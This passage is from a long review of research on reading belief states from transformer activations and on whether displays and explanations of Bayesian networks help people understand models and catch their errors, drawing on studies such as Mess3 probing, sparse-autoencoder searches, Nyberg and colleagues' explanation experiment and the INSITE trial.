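| Tokens so far | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, the token after that is |
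|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | certainly 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | certainly 1 |

A network that kept only its next-token probabilities would treat the two cases alike and make mistakes one step later. Shai and colleagues therefore expected networks trained only to predict the next token to encode the whole belief state in their activations.

### A fractal in the activations

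The main test used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. According to its matrices, the hidden state stays the same 90 percent of the time and switches to each of the others 5 percent of the time. The token matches the new state 85 percent of the time. An observer who sees an A assigns the matching state a probability of 85 percent, which rises to 97.5 percent after a second A. If a B follows, the probability of the A state drops to 54 percent and that of the B state rises to 42 percent. The observer never becomes certain of the hidden state, unlike in the Zero-One-Random process.

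With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the distance from each side gives the probability of the state at the opposite corner. Each token maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy near one corner. Further tokens make copies of the copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal. This pattern is a good test because it is unlikely to appear in a network by accident.

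Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on Mess3 sequences of up to ten tokens. It had four layers and 64 activations per token, and it never received any information about the hidden states. They then fitted a probe, a linear map from the activations a in the final layer to the correct belief b:

b ≈ Wa + c

Here W is a matrix with three rows and 64 columns (not the unembedding matrix), and c is a list of three numbers. Standard linear regression finds the W and c that minimize the squared error.

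The researchers plotted the probe's output for every possible sequence and saw the fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, a typical error of around 2 percentage points. To check whether the probe had enough freedom to draw any shape it was trained to draw, they shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence was paired with another sequence's belief, and fitted the probe again. The targets still formed the same fractal, but the probe now put every point near the centre of the triangle. They also fitted a probe on 20 percent of the data, and the pattern still appeared in the other 80 percent. The pattern was absent at the start of the network's training and emerged gradually.

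These controls are convincing. With only 195 adjustable numbers, the probe could hardly have memorized the picture for all 88,572 different sequences of one to ten tokens. But Mess3 has a weakness as a test of the theory, because an observer can work out the belief from the next-token probabilities alone, so the fractal could be a by-product of the output.

A process called Random-Random-XOR avoids this. It emits two random bits, followed by a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they are the same. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about its five hidden states, and many of them give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues decoded these beliefs from the network and measured the distance between each pair. These distances closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match), but not the distances between the next-token probabilities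 (R² = 0.31). So the activations contained information that doesn't help predict the next token but does help predict later ones.

This time, the probe found the beliefs only in the activations of all the layers together, not in any single layer. The theory can explain this, because a network can drop a distinction in its last layer if the next token doesn't depend on it. Still, a probe with more inputs can fit more easily, so this result is a bit weaker than the one for Mess3. The fit did improve as the network's predictions improved, which supports the result.

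A probe may fail to find beliefs that a network holds. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer, built by hand to solve the same task perfectly, whose beliefs are not linearly readable.

### What one layer contains

Anyone building a display on these results has to choose where in the network to look. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) analyzed one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 and found two fractals. The activations at the end of the layer formed one that matched the correct beliefs, while those halfway through, after the attention step, formed a different one.

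The reason is that the correct update goes through the tokens in order, while attention processes them all in parallel. It can only add up what each past token would imply if it were the only evidence:

halfway value = starting belief + sum over past tokens of (belief given that token alone − starting belief)

With the Mess3 numbers above, two As in a row would give the A state a value of 0.33 + 0.52 + 0.44 = 1.29. This can't be a probability, so the rest of the layer has to correct it. The pattern halfway through the layer makes sense to someone who knows the formula, but a developer who probed the layer at that point and labelled the output "belief" would be displaying an intermediate result of the calculation.

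### Many hidden variables at once

These processes have three to five hidden states. The hidden process behind ordinary language would have far more, and Shai and colleagues concede that a full list of probabilities for it would not fit into a network's activations. The same problem arises in Bayesian networks, where leaving out arrows between variables reduces the number of probabilities needed.

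In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found that transformers can learn to represent independent processes separately without being given that structure. The researchers ran five independent hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs at each step into a single token, so nothing in the data revealed that there were five. A joint belief about all five would vary in 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs need only two dimensions each, or ten in total. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the activations. Each process had its own nearly separate region, and linear probes recovered all five beliefs.

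This is the best answer so far to the worry about size, and it suggests that an inspector could read one variable at a time. But separate beliefs are complete only if the variables are independent given the tokens. In another experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. Correct beliefs about the five processes then depended on each other, because any doubt about whether a token was real affected all five. The network still learned separate beliefs first. When there was a lot of noise, it later added dimensions to represent these dependencies, but with little noise it kept the separate beliefs throughout training. A display of five separate distributions could therefore omit the kind of dependence that makes pollution explain away smoking.

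### Pretrained language models

The networks discussed so far learned only from artificial sequences. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, which had learned from ordinary text, lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution. When the average suddenly jumped from 300 to 700, the model's estimate of the average followed quickly. Its estimate of the spread first increased and took about 300 tokens to return to the correct value, as one would expect from an observer who had become unsure of the distribution.

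Probes could read from the activations which of nine values, from 300 to 700, the average was, with up to 99 percent accuracy. But the activations for these values lie along a curve, and a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked worse the further the averages were from that range. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that a single straight scale is often inadequate and recommend a family of probes, each covering part of the range.

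Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, came closer to reading the parts of a Bayesian model from a neural network. In their task, a language model recommends one of three flights to a user and must infer the user's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. After each of five rounds, the model is told which flight the user preferred. An ideal assistant would start with a prior over the possible preferences and update it every round, so the researchers could calculate the correct beliefs.

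They compared three versions of Gemma-2 9B, a model from Google. One was the original. Another had extra training on the ideal assistant's recommendations, and a third on the flights that users really preferred. Probes tried to decode the belief before the last round (the prior), the belief after it (the posterior), and the change from one round to the next, which stands in for the likelihood:

| Extra training | Error of decoded prior | Error of decoded posterior | Correlation with the correct change |
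|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal assistant's recommendations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Users' real preferences | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The errors are Kullback–Leibler divergences, so zero would be perfect. In the original model, none of the three quantities was readable, and its recommendations were hardly better than chance. A pretrained model therefore doesn't contain a readable belief about everything someone might ask about. Where extra training produced such beliefs, a display could in principle show a prior and a posterior for each preference, much like the bars of a Bayesian network.

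Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, moved on to short stories, for which nobody can calculate a correct belief. After each sentence, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far. They then trained probes to predict these ratings from the model's activations when it processed the story without the question. On new stories, the typical error was about 0.9 points.

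So information about a story's mood is present in the model before anyone asks for it. It is less clear whether this amounts to a belief state, because each rating is an average over the model's probabilities for the numbers 0 to 10. A story that is certainly lukewarm and one that is either joyful or miserable could both get a 5, although the belief states would be very different. The probe also predicts only the model's ratings, so if the model rates a story wrongly, a perfect probe will reproduce the error. An inspector may want that, but it isn't evidence that the model tracks the story's hidden states correctly.

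### A search without labels

All these studies chose a variable first and then looked for it. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find belief states in Gemma-2-9B without deciding in advance what they would be about. The search used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features out of a long list, in this case 16,384. It had four steps:

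1. Group features that point in similar directions.
2. Fit a triangle, or a shape with more corners, to the activations that each group produces on ordinary web text.
3. Keep the groups that fit best. Eleven of the 13 candidates had three corners and two had four.
4. Test whether positions inside the shape behave like beliefs, and compare the candidates with three groups of randomly chosen features.

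The tests are needed because of what Levinson calls the tiling artifact. Suppose that one feature is active in legal texts, another in medical texts and a third in sports reports. Together they span a triangle, and every text has a position in it. But the network may never represent a mixture such as "60 percent legal, 40 percent medical". In that case the features would only divide up the texts, like tiles covering a floor, and the active one would contain all the useful information.

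If the position represents a real mixture, Levinson argues, it should predict the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature can. The test compares the two for the 50 tokens whose probabilities vary most, once with texts near the corners and once with texts in the interior. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one version:

| Group | Possible meaning | Near the corners | In the interior | Steering score |
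|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | Role of a word in the sentence | passed | passed | not tested |
| 512_229 | Complexity of the sentence | passed | passed | not tested |
| 512_471 | Grammatical person or complexity | failed | passed | not tested |
| 512_504 | Role of a word in the sentence | failed | passed | not tested |
| 768_596 | Grammatical person | passed | failed | 0.419 |

According to the paper's text and table rows, none of the random groups passed, but the table's caption mentions one that passed in the interior. Levinson treats the contrast between the candidates and the random groups as the central result, but three random groups are too few to support it. If they had been as likely to pass as the candidates, all three would have failed about 29 percent of the time. Beating the best single feature is also a weak test, because a position in a triangle consists of two independent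 numbers, and two unrelated features could together predict more than either one alone. A fairer test would compare the position with the best pair of features.

For the steering score, Levinson pushed the model's activations towards one corner while it generated text, and another language model judged whether the text matched that corner's description. Group 768_596 had the highest score, 0.419, though one of the random groups was not far below it at 0.358. Levinson emphasizes that 768_596 is the only group to succeed in both prediction and steering, but the other four of the five didn't qualify for steering because the second model could not reliably recognize their corners.

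The details of 768_596 are also discouraging. Its corners seem to stand for the third, first and second person ("she", "I" and "you"). Most of the texts near a corner were near the "you" corner, but the judging model assigned them to that corner only 7 percent of the time. In the interior, where a mixture ought to matter most, position had no predictive power (an R² of −0.003, compared with 0.093 for the best single feature).

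Levinson calls all this preliminary evidence, which seems fair for the two groups that passed both versions but too strong for the rest. The search itself may be part of the difficulty. On a small transformer trained on five known processes, it found all five without help, but the groups predicted the correct beliefs only moderately well, with an average R² of 0.61. The search could therefore give quite an imprecise picture of a real belief state in Gemma.

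### A variable planted in text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, found a compromise between artificial sequences and real language. Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 short documents, and at each token Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated feature directions. The eight directions formed a ring. The active one stayed the same with a probability of 95 percent and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. This is a hidden Markov model whose states nobody could see in the text. (The text is not entirely natural. In one sample, a game "will keep a relaxing feeling with a definite imperative aim".)

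Jerpelea knew the ring and could calculate how each direction changed Gemma's token probabilities, so the update rule gave the correct belief at every token. A new transformer with 110 million weights then learned from the documents alone. A probe on its activations predicted the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The state with the highest decoded probability was the true one 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. The ideal observer was right only 76.2 percent of the time, because each token carries very little evidence.

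Two control networks help measure how much of this result depends on the ring. One learned from text without any planted variable, and its activations contained little of the belief. The other learned from text with the same eight directions, but with jumps to any other state instead of only to neighbours. It reached an R² of 0.41 on the original documents, 0.08 below the original network. So most of the result comes from recognizing which direction is currently active, and only the difference of 0.08 reflects knowledge of how the hidden state moves. Jerpelea checked this using only the part of each document before the first jump, where the ring can't help, and found that the original network and the second control did equally well.

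A separate test supports the conclusion that the network had learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, again using only text before the first jump, and checked how well the eight averages fitted onto a circle. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible ways to arrange eight states on a ring. In both control networks, the true order's fit was unremarkable.

This is good evidence that a transformer can detect a hidden variable amid everything else in a text. It doesn't show that the hidden variables of real language have such tidy dynamics, and Jerpelea acknowledges that the experiment shares this limitation with the original work.

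### When nobody knows the hidden states

The main objection to this view is that researchers have confirmed decoded beliefs as correct only where they already knew the hidden process, and an inspector who needs a display usually doesn't know it. For example, nobody can calculate the correct probability that a letter is sarcastic, so nobody can train a probe to reproduce it.

People test probes as they test other instruments, by checking them against known values before trusting them with unknown ones. But a thermometer that is accurate in water will also be accurate in milk, whereas a probe for Mess3 can't detect sarcasm, because each new variable needs a new probe. Sarfati and colleagues' results suggest that even a probe for one variable may fail outside its tested range.

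A more theoretical reply is that belief states must be there, whether or not anyone can check them. Shai and colleagues point out that a hidden Markov model can describe any collection of token sequences if it is allowed infinitely many states. A network that predicts as well as possible has to distinguish all pasts that lead to different futures. This is a reason to look for belief states, but real networks don't predict as well as possible. The theory also doesn't imply that the hidden states will correspond to anything with a name, and they could be as hard to label as the corners of Levinson's best groups.

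The most practical reply is to test the probabilities against known outcomes instead of correct beliefs. Suppose a language model processes the first half of several thousand detective stories, and a probe learns to give each suspect a probability of guilt. The endings show who is guilty, so an inspector can check these probabilities without knowing what a perfect reader should believe halfway through. If suspects given a probability of 70 percent turn out to be guilty about 70 percent of the time in new stories, the readout is calibrated. If it also separates the guilty from the innocent better than simple statistics about the stories would, it is informative. The inspector could then rely on it for similar stories, though the network itself might not use what the probe found.

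## Do people understand a model better after seeing its structure?

A calibrated probability of guilt, like a posterior in a Bayesian network, is useful only to someone who can understand it. The four views lead to different expectations about how well people will understand these probabilities.

If a displayed model is transparent, people who see its nodes, arrows and probabilities should be able to work out why it reached a conclusion, or find out by changing the findings. Those who think each inference needs its own explanation expect users to understand the parts but still be unable to account for the result. Statisticians who judge priors by simulated data would expect people to learn little from a plot of one parameter and more from seeing how that parameter affects the data. The view that neural networks hold readable probabilities does not imply a separate answer, because a prior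 and a posterior decoded from activations would probably appear on screen as two sets of bars, which people would presumably find as easy or hard to read as any others.

Some researchers ask people whether they understand a model, while others test them with questions that have right answers. The two methods can give different results, and much of the evidence on Bayesian networks comes from people's own reports of whether they understand.

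### Pictures of Bayes' rule

The smallest network in which evidence can change a belief has two nodes and one arrow, and psychologists have used problems of this size for decades. *Benefits of Visualization in the Mammography Problem* (Khan, Breslav and colleagues, 2015) gives a standard example. Of 1,000 women screened for breast cancer at age forty, 10 have cancer. Eight of these 10 get a positive mammogram, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. How many of the women with a positive mammogram have cancer? The answer is 8 out of 103, but only 5 percent of participants in a 2012 study got it right.

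A picture of the groups, such as a tree, nested circles or a grid with an icon for each woman, might help. Studies of such pictures have had conflicting results, according to a review of earlier work in *Does Interacting Help Users Better Understand the Structure of Probabilistic Models?* (Taka, Stein and Williamson, 2022). In 2009, Gary Brase found that people did better with icons than with shaded areas or no picture. In 2012, Micallef and colleagues found that diagrams reduced errors if the text beside them explained the problem without numbers. Ottley and colleagues then tested both ideas online with a more diverse group of people and replicated neither result.

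Khan and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had compared pictures containing different amounts of information. They made five diagrams with the same content and tested them on 700 people, along with a text-only version and one that added a list of every relevant number so nobody had to calculate anything. Records of people's actions on the page indicate that they used the diagrams, but the diagrams did not make their answers more accurate.

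The earlier evidence is also mixed on whether interacting with a picture helps people more than just looking at it. Tsai and colleagues found in 2011 that a grid with checkboxes, which let people show or hide groups, greatly improved accuracy. But the people with the grid read the problem in whole numbers, while the comparison group read it in percentages, which most people find harder. In 2018, Khan and two colleagues found that people did worse with a tree diagram if they had to drag its labels into place. It is unclear how firm that result is, because *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?* (Mosca, Ottley and Chang, 2021) calls the drop significant in one passage and not significant in another.

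Mosca and colleagues therefore kept the wording constant. In their problem, 6 of 100 people have a disease. Four of those 6 test positive, and so do 16 of the 94 healthy people. Participants had to say how many people test positive and how many of those have the disease. With a fixed grid of icons, 57 percent answered both parts correctly, compared with 53 percent with checkboxes. The difference could easily be due to chance, and with 472 participants, a true gain of about 5 points from the checkboxes is still possible.

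Only 43 percent of the people who had checkboxes used them. Those who did were right 70 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for those who did not. Using the checkboxes may have helped, but people who bother to click are probably also people who read the question carefully, and Mosca and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

A second experiment, with 1,980 new participants, tested five kinds of interaction, and none of them helped. People with good spatial ability did worse when hovering over the text highlighted the matching icons, by somewhere between 9 and 30 percentage points. This finding is weaker than it looks because the second experiment had no group with a fixed picture. The comparison is with participants from the first experiment, who had received a base payment of $1.80 instead of $0.80 and had seen a separate page of instructions. People with poor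 spatial ability seemed to do worse when the icons were scattered at random than when each group was in one place.

Software for Bayesian networks would solve these problems instantly, so people who fail them might still use a network well. But the results count against the idea that people who can see all the parts will understand what follows from them. Mosca and colleagues' participants only had to add 4 and 16 and then copy the 4, and more than 40 percent of those with a fixed picture got it wrong. Some may have rushed through to get paid. The rest are unlikely to have struggled with the arithmetic. They probably didn't see which numbers the question was about, and a display of the whole problem doesn't show which ones matter.

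Diagrams may be more useful for teaching. Taka and colleagues mention a 1989 study in which people reasoned better after training with diagrams and tables. They also mention a 2001 study in which some learners practised with counts of people and others practised putting probabilities into Bayes' rule. Those who used counts improved more, and their improvement lasted longer. Participants in both studies were first taught how to use the pictures, so neither result depends on the pictures being self-explanatory.

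### A test with right answers

The best test of explanations for whole networks is *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* by Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025). They began with the problem that sank the evidence balance sheet, where smoking was worth 0.82 or 1.49 bits depending on when the user entered it. Their solution is to treat every finding as if it were the last one to arrive:

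contribution of a finding = P(target | all findings) − P(target | all findings except this one)

INSITE's quick analysis makes the same comparison, but not in percentage points. For the smoker in high pollution with a positive X-ray and no shortness of breath, the X-ray contributes +8 points, smoking and pollution +4 each, and the absence of shortness of breath −9. The order of the findings no longer matters. However, the contributions add up to only about 7 points, while the four findings together raised the probability of cancer by more than 9.

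The program also applies this measure to arrows, by calculating a finding's contribution with and without an arrow and attributing the difference to the arrow. In the main example, the probability of a fictitious skin condition called Dermascare depends on whether a patient has visited a certain beach and used a certain sunscreen. Learning that a patient used the sunscreen raises the probability of Dermascare by 28 points. The direct arrow accounts for −4 points, because the sunscreen itself gives slight protection. The other +32 points come through the beach, since people who use the sunscreen have probably been there. A user who saw only the total would probably blame the sunscreen.

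If other findings substantially change a finding's contribution, the explanation gives the contribution without them, then what they change, then the contribution with them. Whether the contribution changes can depend on the unit. For the lung cancer patient, smoking contributes 4.3 points whether or not the doctor knows about the pollution, so by this measure the two causes don't interact. In bits, knowing about the pollution cuts the weight of smoking by almost half. Both calculations are correct, but they would give a user different ideas of how the model works.

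Nyberg and colleagues present their explanations in text and graphics. A text box lists the findings in order of their contribution, describes each contribution with a phrase such as "moderately increases", and explains each path arrow by arrow. The graphics give almost the same information by colouring the findings and arrows, fading the parts that matter little, and playing an animation along each path. The researchers wrote and drew the explanations by hand, following templates that a program could later fill in.

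The researchers recruited people in Britain through an online platform, and 124 of them passed a tutorial on Bayesian networks and went on to the main test. Everyone saw the network with its probability bars, and each person also got the text, the graphics, both or neither, with 30 to 32 people in each group. The test had 40 multiple-choice questions about two small invented networks, and each correct answer earned 25 pence. The researchers made two versions of each network, with different correct answers, to prevent people from relying on common sense.

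The explanations helped a lot with three types of question. The table shows by how much each format multiplied the odds of a correct answer, compared with the group that had no explanation:

| Type of question | Text | Graphics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much a finding contributes | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| How one finding changes the effect of another | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Which paths a finding works through | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

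Multiplying the odds by 13.5 would raise an even chance of being right to 93 percent. The gains ranged from 0.21 to 0.51 marks per question, with one mark for a correct answer. These results may understate how much the graphics help, because the people who got them happened to score worst on a test of spatial ability, although adjusting for this didn't change the conclusions. The evidence that text and graphics work better together is weak. Only two of eight comparisons supported it, and the appendix gives one of these a p-value of 0.075, which would not count as significant.

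The explanations made no detectable difference on questions that required a further step of reasoning. For example, suppose that somebody who already knows all four findings also learns that the patient ate a brand of ice cream sold mainly at the beach. Does Dermascare become more probable? According to the explanation, a visit to the beach raises the probability of Dermascare, but the user has to realize that the ice cream is evidence of such a visit. There were only three of these questions, so the test could have missed a small benefit, but any benefit was clearly smaller than the one on ordinary questions about paths.

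It is doubtful how much the participants understood. Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that users could take many answers quite directly from the text. One question asked whether the sunscreen, by way of the beach, "greatly", "moderately" or "slightly" increases the probability of Dermascare, and the text box contained the words "greatly increases". People could answer correctly by finding the right sentence. Doing so would help a doctor who wants to know which finding mattered most, but it wouldn't let the doctor predict how the model will respond to the next finding.

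The comparison group also had less to work with than ordinary users do, because the experiment ran on a survey platform where nobody could enter or remove findings or open the probability tables. In a normal program, a user could delete the finding about the sunscreen and see the probability of Dermascare drop by 28 points, which is what the first type of question asks about. Separating the two paths would be harder, since the user would have to edit the network itself. So people who favour explaining each inference can claim that users learn things from the explanations that they don't learn from a still picture of the network. The experiment doesn't show that explanations are better than an interactive display. It also had no group that saw only the model's answer, so it can't show whether the picture of the network helped.

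### Moving the parameters

Taka and colleagues tested interactive plots of statistical models with priors. For the experiment, they added selection boxes from their Interactive Probabilistic Models Explorer to a pair plot. Thirteen people used the interactive version, and another thirteen saw static versions of the same plots. Everyone answered 19 questions about three models. Everything on the screen, including the simulated data, came from the priors, because the researchers thought real observations might obscure the structure.

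The first was a simple model of temperatures, with one parameter for the average and another for the spread. The second produced random numbers between a − c and a + c. The third predicted reaction times from the number of days. It was hierarchical, meaning that it had priors whose parameters had their own priors. Each model contained a parameter with no connection to the data. The questions were about which parameters affected the data, how they affected it, and how the whole model fitted together.

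Interaction made little difference with the temperatures. The clearest gains came with the second model, which both groups found hard, and in a question about the levels of the third. One question about the second model shows how interaction can help. Most prior samples of its unconnected parameter, b, were near zero and few were high, so the cloud in the scatterplot narrowed towards high values of b and the random numbers looked less variable there. People with the fixed plot often seem to have been misled by this. Those with the interactive version could select a range of high values and see that the spread of the random numbers stayed about the same. However, selecting samples can also create false patterns when few remain.

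These results are suggestive at best. With 13 people in each group, a difference as large as 12 correct answers against 7 would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, so one or two such differences would be expected across 19 questions. It is somewhat reassuring that the gains are concentrated in the unfamiliar model and the hierarchical one, where one would expect them. People with a fixed plot had slightly more training in statistics, so differences in training can't explain why they did worse.

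This experiment gives some support to both the first view and the statisticians. People learned about a model by manipulating simulated data and the parameters behind it in the model's display, without anyone explaining an inference to them. But the questions were about how the parameters work, not whether the priors were sensible, so someone could answer all 19 correctly without noticing that a model for reaction times produces negative ones.

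One possible reason interaction helped here but not with the grids of icons is that it showed users new information. Mosca and colleagues' checkboxes only highlighted or hid numbers that were already in the text, whereas selecting a range of samples shows a conditional distribution that users could otherwise only guess from the shape of a cloud. This would also explain why interaction added little for the temperatures, where users could already see the answer in the shape of the cloud. If this explanation is right, what-if questions in a Bayesian network should help too, because each one gives a posterior that users could not read off the tables.

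### What people say they understand

Other studies asked people for their opinion of an explanation. Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, presented 20 people with a murder case in which Mark is dead with stab wounds and Jane has testified that she had a knife. Participants played the detective and received notes from their assistants in five formats: the plain network, a tree of arguments based on Timmer's support graphs, a set of scenarios with their probabilities, a three-level table from an earlier version of Kyrimi's method, and a description in words of the most probable explanation.

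Participants found the plain network and the scenarios easiest to understand, and 11 of the 20 said the network gave them the most insight, compared with four for the scenarios and three for the description in words. People preferred the plain network to four methods that researchers had designed to explain it, which is the strongest support for the view that a display is enough. The scenarios had an advantage because the murder case came from the paper that introduced them. The table did worst, and 13 people could not draw any conclusion from it. It had been designed for medical predictions, however, and several participants found its levels confusing even though the survey included a guide to reading them.

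Butz and colleagues did not check whether the detectives were right, and say they measured perception, not actual understanding. Nyberg and colleagues cite the full study, *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), as a rare earlier test of comprehension, which seems too generous. Butz explains in *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* (2024), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the study, that it recorded whether users indicated that they understood, "no matter if there is an actual causal understanding or not".

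Sevilla and colleagues compared their factor arguments with a newer version of Kyrimi's method and with a baseline that showed the probability bars before and after the evidence, plus one sentence about the change. They asked 25 computer scientists and engineers from their own professional network, and left out four who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it. Each person saw two cases from the chest clinic network and rated every explanation from 1 to 5:

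| Explanation | Easy to follow | Helped to understand the update | Votes for best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars before and after | 3.63 | 3.24 | 9 |
| Kyrimi's method | 2.93 | 3.15 | 5 |
| Factor arguments | 3.83 | 4.10 | 27 |

People always saw the bars first, so they already knew the case when they reached the other two explanations. That could have helped the factor arguments, but it would have helped Kyrimi's method just as much, and people rated his method no higher than the bars. The order of the two longer explanations varied, so the comparison between them is fair. The statistical test of the votes overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats 41 votes from 21 people as if 41 people had voted.

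Kyrimi's method thus came last or nearly last in two studies. Some of Sevilla and colleagues' participants did not see why the method ignored some of the evidence, or what it meant for a factor not to support a change. Neither study included the emergency doctors Kyrimi and colleagues designed it for, who might have filled in the missing reasons themselves.

Babakov and colleagues then tried factor arguments on 124 members of the general public, in a separate study from Nyberg and colleagues', which also had 124 participants. After an introduction with a video, the participants took a short quiz. About 98 percent knew what Bayesian networks are for, and 85 percent knew that evidence can work against the direction of an arrow. Only 65 percent could pick out an example of a node. Most of the others chose "the probability that a patient has lung cancer" or an arrow between two nodes. Users like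 these would need a good deal of explanation of the nodes and arrows in a display before any explanation of inference.

Each participant then saw one of two predictions about a car accident. In one case, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment cost about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage from 12.8 to 55.3 percent. Participants rated their prediction without an explanation, then read the factor arguments and gave further ratings. Most agreed that the unexplained prediction was clear, and agreed even more strongly that it needed an explanation. After reading the explanation, most agreed that it was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust.

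The study design can't support Babakov and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations significantly improved understanding and trust. People always saw the prediction without an explanation first, and rated whether it was clear and justified and whether they needed an explanation. They then saw the explanation and rated that instead. No statement appeared both times, so the ratings can't be compared to measure a change, and the paper reports them only as bar charts, without averages or tests. The analysis also covers just 88 people. Of the 36 left out, 25 had answered fewer than four of the five quiz questions correctly, so the people most likely to struggle with an explanation were missing.

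The written comments are more useful than the ratings. Before the explanation, many people wanted to know how much each fact had counted and how the model had weighed conflicting facts. After it, several were confused because the words did not match the bars. In one argument, the evidence "weakly raises the likelihood" of severe damage, while the bars showed a jump of more than 42 points. The words described a single path and the bars showed the combined effect of everything, but the screen did not make this clear. Others asked where the initial probabilities came from, and an explanation of an inference cannot answer that.

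Ratings like these carry some information about understanding, but not enough to rank two explanations that are close together. Nyberg and colleagues tested participants and, at the end of the experiment, asked them to rate the system's usability from 0 to 100. The average rating was between 57 and 60 in the groups with explanations and 50 in the group without. Participants who had answered more questions correctly tended to give higher ratings, although nobody had told them their marks. The correlation was 0.41, so marks account for only about 17 percent of the variation in ratings.

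People's opinions of their own understanding can also be systematically wrong. In Taka and colleagues' experiment, people with the interactive plots were more confident overall. On one question, about which parameters of the hierarchical model were related, they were noticeably more confident than the other group but no more accurate. If the experiment had measured only opinions, the plots would have seemed to help with this question.

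The risk is greatest for factor arguments, because their calculations are approximate. A user could rate one five out of five for clarity and still get the wrong probability from it.

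## Do displays help people catch a wrong model or a wrong conclusion?

Someone can follow a model's reasoning perfectly and still not notice that its conclusion is wrong. For example, a model might multiply the odds of cancer by 4.5 after a positive X-ray, when the clinic's X-ray machine is so unreliable that the true figure is 2. A doctor who understands the model could repeat its calculation without noticing the error. To catch it, the doctor has to compare the model with something outside it, such as experience with the machine.

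The people responsible for a model have to reject its bad outputs and accept its good ones. Lacave and Díez recommend explanations for two purposes that can conflict. While a system is being tested, explanations help its builders find and correct wrong information. Once it is in use, they are good "for convincing the user of the correctness of the results". But an explanation that is equally convincing when the results are wrong does more harm than the number alone. A fair test of explanations therefore needs some cases in which the model is right and some in which it is wrong.

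### The INSITE trial

Suermondt and Cooper, in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, measured how INSITE, the program that leaves out findings to see which ones mattered, affects medical decisions. Six anaesthesia residents and seven medical students read ten short cases, each describing a patient around the time of surgery and listing nine monitor readings. They wrote down the possible diagnoses and what they would do next, then consulted ALARM, the patient-monitoring network with 37 nodes, and answered again.

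Each person saw only ALARM's probabilities for half of the cases, and could also get explanations of them from INSITE for the other half. This produced 65 case readings with INSITE available and 65 without it. An anaesthetist who had worked on neither program judged which diagnoses were correct.

| Result after consulting the computer | Readings without explanations | Readings with explanations |
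|---|---|---|
| Share of incorrect diagnoses grew | 6 | 0 |
| Share of incorrect diagnoses shrank | 13 | 16 |
| At least one new incorrect diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Planned actions became more confident | 19 | 31 |
| Planned actions became less confident | 10 | 4 |
| User thought ALARM's model too simple for the case | 14 | 24 |

The explanations mainly stopped people from adding wrong diagnoses. Suermondt and Cooper give p-values of 0.01 for the first row and 0.03 for the third. Both values match a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.03 and 0.06. The tests also treat the 130 readings as independent, although they came from 13 people, so one or two confused participants could account for much of the difference.

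The last row is the most encouraging for oversight. Suermondt and Cooper think the explanations showed users how limited ALARM was and how many possibilities it left out. This is plausible, since an anaesthetist who follows the path from a finding to a diagnosis may notice that it leaves out a condition that should matter. However, the p-value is 0.10, which most researchers would not call significant, though Suermondt and Cooper do.

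A bigger limitation of the trial is that the researchers, to avoid misleading anyone, chose only cases in which ALARM's most probable diagnosis was correct. As they point out, better performance therefore meant more agreement with the computer. A participant who believed everything on the screen would have done very well. The researchers leave open whether explanations would create false confidence when ALARM is wrong. Their results make this a serious worry, because participants who saw explanations planned bolder actions more often.

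### Debugging HEPAR II and Prostanet

People who build a network are more likely than its users to catch errors, because they are looking for them. Several reports describe builders doing this with Elvira, the Spanish research program that colours arrows and compares cases. According to Lacave and Díez, developers used it to debug HEPAR II, a network for diagnosing liver disorders. Lacave and Díez (2003) report in *Knowledge Acquisition in PROSTANET* that Elvira's explanations also helped in choosing the structure of a prostate cancer network and refining a urologist's probability estimates.

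Luque and Díez report more specifically that the coloured arrows exposed probabilities that contradicted the experts' views about which factors make others more or less likely. If a liver specialist believes that heavy drinking makes a fatty liver more likely, but the arrow is blue, people can see that something is wrong without knowing the true probability. The specialist has in effect answered the same question in words and in numbers, and the colour shows that the answers disagree.

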